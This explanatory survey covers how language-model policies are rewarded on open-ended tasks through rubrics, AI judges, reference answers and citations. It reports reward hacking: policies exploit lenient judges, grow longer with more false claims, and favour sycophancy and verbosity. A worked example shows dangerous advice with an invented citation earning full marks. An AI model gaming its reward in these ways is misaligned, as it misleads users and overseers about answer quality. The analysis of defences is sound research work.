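In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on questions about medicine and science. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average, labelling each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy then wrote 16 answers without seeing the rubric, GPT-4o-mini judged them against it, and GRPO made the better answers more probable.

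The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria. In the explicit version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which count as met if the answer avoids them. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

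Suppose a user has had lower back pain for three days and asks what to do. The table shows a rubric with four criteria and how two answers meet it.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that new back pain usually improves within weeks | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises staying active instead of resting in bed | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Names loss of bladder control as a reason to seek urgent care | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
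| Suggests an over-the-counter painkiller | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.89** | **1.00** |

Answer A is short and correct. Answer B recommends taking ibuprofen and naproxen together for faster relief, which raises the risk of stomach bleeding, and cites an invented study in support. B gets full marks, including the last 0.3 points for the dangerous advice itself, because no criterion covers drug combinations or false citations. If the rubric included a pitfall criterion about combining painkillers, A would score 0.92 and B 0.75, but whoever wrote the rubric would have had to foresee the mistake.

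This method relies mainly on the reference answers to determine what counts as correct. One training question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis. An essential criterion requires the reference answer's dose of about 150 milliequivalents. If that figure is wrong, or if another dose would be equally safe, the rubric penalises good answers that give a different dose.

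### How well rubrics work

The implicit version did best. Compared with a policy trained on the judge's marks without a rubric, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

Gunjal and colleagues measured the rubric's own contribution in a separate experiment, training policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing them on 1,000 others.

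| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a person | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone, or a rubric written without one, produced about two thirds of the total improvement. The researchers say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed the reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. More notably, rubrics written by a model that had a reference answer did about as well as rubrics written by people, and they cost far less.

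The details of the rubric had little effect on the score. Removing the importance labels raised it slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because language models struggle to anticipate the mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording may also make the pitfalls less effective. Of two published examples, one describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, while the other is an instruction to avoid one. A judge that read both literally and applied the same scoring rule to each would score one of them backwards.

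Rubrics identify which requirement an answer has failed. Jin and colleagues used this in training their model to write web applications. When an application did worse than the others in its group, the algorithm gave the code responsible for a failed requirement three times the usual weight, so that training discouraged that code more than the rest. Rubrics can also supplement a verifiable reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right.

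### Policies that exploit rubrics

A policy can exploit a rubric by producing answers that the judge wrongly marks as meeting a criterion, or answers that meet every criterion but are bad in other respects. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They work at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues developed their method.

To study the first, the researchers trained policies against two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check whether the answers met the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit. They counted a credit as incorrect only if all three rejected it.

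With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were incorrect rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge's scores kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in much the same way as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

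The rise in incorrect credits may partly be a side effect of slower learning. Once a policy stops improving, it earns fewer new correct credits, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the total. But HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, also fell. Under GPT-4o-mini, they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450.

The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In another fifth of the mistakes, the judge gave credit to an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same.

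A better judge did not solve the second problem. The researchers compared answers from the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B with those it gave before training. With the rubric, three strong models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

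The rubrics' weighting helps explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the policy's medical answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims.

In the comparison without a rubric, however, the models had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they probably made the reversal larger. No people compared the two sets of answers.

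Developers have proposed several defences:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that a policy cannot rely on a fixed template.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses exact checks where it can and shows the judge only the material it needs for each criterion.
- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gives judges known biases to study how exploitation begins. It lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the usual exploits.

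Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a stronger judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the scores given by the stronger models.

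Neither this test nor leaving out criteria at random can reveal anything the rubric doesn't cover. Developers can add criteria for new faults, but only after someone notices them.

### Language models as judges

An AI judge can also compare answers without a rubric for each prompt. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model chooses between two responses according to a written principle, such as avoiding harm. Its choices then replace those of human raters in training. People write the principles, but the judge model determines how they apply to each pair of responses. General principles can miss what matters for a particular question. When Gunjal and colleagues used the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and correct, the policy did worse than when each prompt had its own rubric.

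Some developers train the judge to reason before it gives a score. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter policy attempt mathematics problems whose answers a simple program could not check. GPT-OSS-120B marked each attempt as correct or incorrect. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to write out its reasoning and give a verdict, with a reward of 1 if it agreed with GPT-OSS-120B and 0 if it did not. Finally, they used the judge's scores to train the smaller policy.

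The policy trained with the reasoning judge averaged 43.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for a policy trained on the same problems with a conventional reward model. On creative writing prompts, their win rates were 14.7% and 8.5%, respectively. But the reasoning judge was four times the size of the conventional reward model, so these results do not isolate the effect of reasoning. The judge also relied on a larger language model's verdicts, and any mistakes in those verdicts could pass to the judge and then to the policy.

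### Ranked reference answers

Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one, for AI judges as well as human raters. *Tournament Style RL*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses comparisons to train policies on tasks such as telling jokes and giving supportive advice. Before training, the researchers collect a small set of reference answers of varying quality and rank them. During training, a judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the answer's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins.

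For example, with ten references, a joke that beats seven of them scores 0.7. If the judge gets one comparison wrong, the score changes by only 0.1. The references stay the same throughout training, so early and late scores are comparable. If the policy's answers were compared only with one another, their average win rate would always be 50%, even if they were all getting better or worse. However, once every answer beats all ten references, they all score 1 and the policy can learn nothing more from the reward.

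The method outperformed existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind also preferred its outputs. The references make the scale stable, but which joke is rated funnier still depends on the judge, so a judge biased toward puns will reward them whichever references are used.

### Errors and biases of AI judges

AI judges differ greatly in accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of several judges with the majority verdict of their three stronger models. The table shows how often each judge made each kind of mistake, as a share of all medical criteria.

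| Judge | Credit given wrongly | Credit withheld wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Most of these judges were too generous, and a policy can exploit generosity more easily than strictness. The researchers also compared judges with medical and science experts, using answers from older models. On a measure of accuracy that gives passes and failures equal weight, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. Although this gap is modest, the two judges differed greatly in how far policies could exploit them. The three stronger models scored 79.7 to 80.9, hardly better than GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the credits that it gave and they rejected may have been correct.

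A judge without a reference answer may assess how plausible an answer looks rather than whether it is right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that training could exploit this, and that a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. The figure fell to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the policy's. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, and a joke or a eulogy has no single answer for the judge to commit to.

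The order of two answers can also sway a judge. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, asked models which of two papers had more citations, and gave credit only if a model chose correctly in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 5.3%, which suggests it mostly chose by position, although some of its replies may have been unusable. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%. Developers can reduce this bias by judging each pair in both orders, as Whitehouse and colleagues do.

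Other biases are harder to cancel because they depend on the text itself, so showing the judge both orders doesn't remove them. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) lists a preference for verbose answers among the known problems, and AI judges also favoured agreeable answers in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

### Sending a judge's objections to an outside check

A language model can help determine the reward without making the final judgment. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *RLAC* (2026), one model writes an answer and another, the critic, names the point on which the answer is most likely to fail. An external tool then checks that point, and the critic gets the reward if the objection is right. Otherwise the writer does. A single check can be enough because an answer fails if it misses any requirement, and the critic learns to look for the one most likely to be missed.

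The researchers tested this on short biographies, using Wikipedia to check the facts. In eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model, 88.9% of the stated facts were correct after training, compared with 65.3% before it and 72.3% after training with a conventional reward model. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% but took almost six times as many checks. The number of correct facts also rose slightly, so the gain in accuracy did not come only from saying less.

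This method comes closer than the others to supplying ground truth because it relies on an authority outside the judge, but only for requirements that the tool can check. The tool can check the dates in a eulogy, for example, but not whether the speech is too sentimental.

### Rewards built from reference answers

Developers can also remove the judge from training and measure how closely an answer resembles a good one. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with two kinds of automatic check. For content, a language model lists the key points of a reference answer and picks out keywords for each. For style, it writes short programs to check properties such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of the two scores.

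The content score depends on the order of the keywords as well as their presence. For each key point, it is

length of the longest shared sequence / length of the longer keyword list

Suppose a reference answer about a sprained ankle has the keywords rest, ice, compression and elevation. A response that mentions ice, then rest, then elevation matches only two keywords in the right order, either "ice, elevation" or "rest, elevation", so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. Yet it covers three of the four points, and the order of rest and ice hardly matters. A response that advises against all four, in the right order, would score 1.

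The researchers use three references for each prompt and take the best match for each key point, which makes the score less dependent on one wording. The score still measures resemblance to the references. A program can verify that a word is present, but not that the sentence containing it is true. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, keywords and style checks used for scoring.

Starting from a 7-billion-parameter base model, the method nevertheless averaged 39.8 on five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, compared with 37.3 for a conventional reward model and 37.2 for a judge with rubrics. Imitating ten times as many reference answers gave 38.5, so the advantage over plain imitation was small. About four fifths of the gain over the reward model came from two benchmarks that test whether a model follows explicit instructions. On the other three, which assess answers more generally, the two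 methods scored similarly. The automatic checks seem to have taught the policy to meet stated requirements more than to write better answers overall.

### What citations and votes measure

Some communities already record which work they value. Tong and colleagues used citations to train language models to judge research ideas. From the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, the models learned to predict which had more citations, using 720,341 such pairs. The 30-billion-parameter model picked the right paper in both presentation orders 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training data.

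This task has a ground truth because anyone can count citations, but the researchers also define scientific taste by the citations a paper can be expected to receive. A citation shows that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning, perhaps for a deep result, a convenient dataset, a fashionable topic or a well-known mistake. Matching papers by field and date removes some of these differences, but not the popularity of a topic within a field. In one published example, the judge favoured a paper on an optimisation algorithm partly because such algorithms stay useful for longer than methods for producing data. That may predict citations well, but it is weak evidence of which paper was better research.

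Votes have similar limits. For example, the Reddit votes that Fein and colleagues used measure what readers of one forum liked. Both signals are cheap to collect and reflect many people's reactions, but those people were not answering the developer's question.

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a policy that proposes research ideas. The policy writes several ideas in response to a paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its win rate. The judge was trained on abstracts of completed papers, but a proposal has no results yet, so the policy might earn reward by promising impressive ones. The researchers report that the trained policy's ideas have higher potential impact than those of the original models. This claim depends on a judge's predictions, because citations cannot confirm the impact of ideas that nobody has carried out.

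### Transfer between verifiable and open-ended tasks

Developers would have less need for rubrics, AI judges and reference answers if training on verifiable tasks also improved open-ended answers. Most comparisons cannot test whether it does, because they change both the prompts and the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately.

Each training run used the same 4-billion-parameter base model, the same PPO settings and 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with the known one, or from a reward model that never saw the known answer. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation.

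| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

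Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, falling behind only on AIME, the hardest test, by 2.6 points. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training on mathematics with a verifier achieved 71% of the chat-trained policy's gain on Arena-Hard and 45% of its gain on AlpacaEval 2. Both the prompts and the reward mattered for conversation. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the training prompts were questions from many subjects, but little when they were mathematics problems, which leave few ways for good answers to differ. The experiment could not test chat prompts with a verifier, because no verifier can score them.

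Developers can also combine a verifier with a reward model. A policy trained on equal parts mathematics and chat, with the reward model scoring both, reached 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. Using the verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score to 81.0 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 46.5.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. Alternatively, almost any reinforcement learning may bring out mathematical ability that a base model already has. Jiang and colleagues trained a different 3-billion-parameter base model with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 54.0 to 59.7, about as high as with a real reward model (59.6). Their 7-billion-parameter model showed no such gain with either kind of reward. Yin and colleagues' main comparison does not include a random reward, so it cannot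 distinguish between these explanations. Their policies also gained about 24 points on a programming test after training on mathematics or chat, even though the mathematics set contained almost no programming prompts. This suggests that much of the improvement was general.

The results for conversation are also less certain than those for mathematics, because a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged them. The chat-trained policy still led on Arena-Hard, 77.0 to 62.8, after an adjustment for length and formatting, so those two features are unlikely to explain its lead. However, the reward model and the judge could share other biases.

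### When the evaluation shares the reward's biases

In most of these methods, a language model supplies or shapes the reward, and another language model, or the same one, evaluates the trained model. If both give higher scores to long or confident answers, a policy can appear to improve by learning to write them. In Gunjal and colleagues' study, HealthBench's physician-written criteria provided an independent standard, but GPT-4o-mini both applied those criteria and judged answers during training.

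Using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger models as judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When given the rubric, these models preferred the trained policy by a wide margin, but their preference reversed without it. An evaluation can therefore share a bias with the reward through its criteria as well as through its judge.

The most reliable results are those that do not depend on a language model's opinion of the answer.

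| Source of the reward | Most independent check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics written from reference answers | Multiple-choice science questions | Quality of open-ended medical advice |
| A judge that reasons before scoring | Mathematics benchmarks | Quality of creative writing |
| Ranked reference answers | Blind comparisons by people | Errors that people miss |
| Keywords and style checks | Instructions that a program can verify | Accuracy and general quality |
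| Citations | Citation counts of papers not used in training | Value of the policy's own ideas |

*Tournament Style RL* has the most direct evidence about open-ended answers, because people compared the outputs without knowing which method produced them. Mahmoud and colleagues had human experts check how well the judges applied criteria to older models' answers, but did not have them compare policies before and after training.

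Human evaluation brings back rater error. Evaluators should at least judge the whole answer without seeing the rubric used in training, because seeing it may lead them to overlook the same faults its author did.
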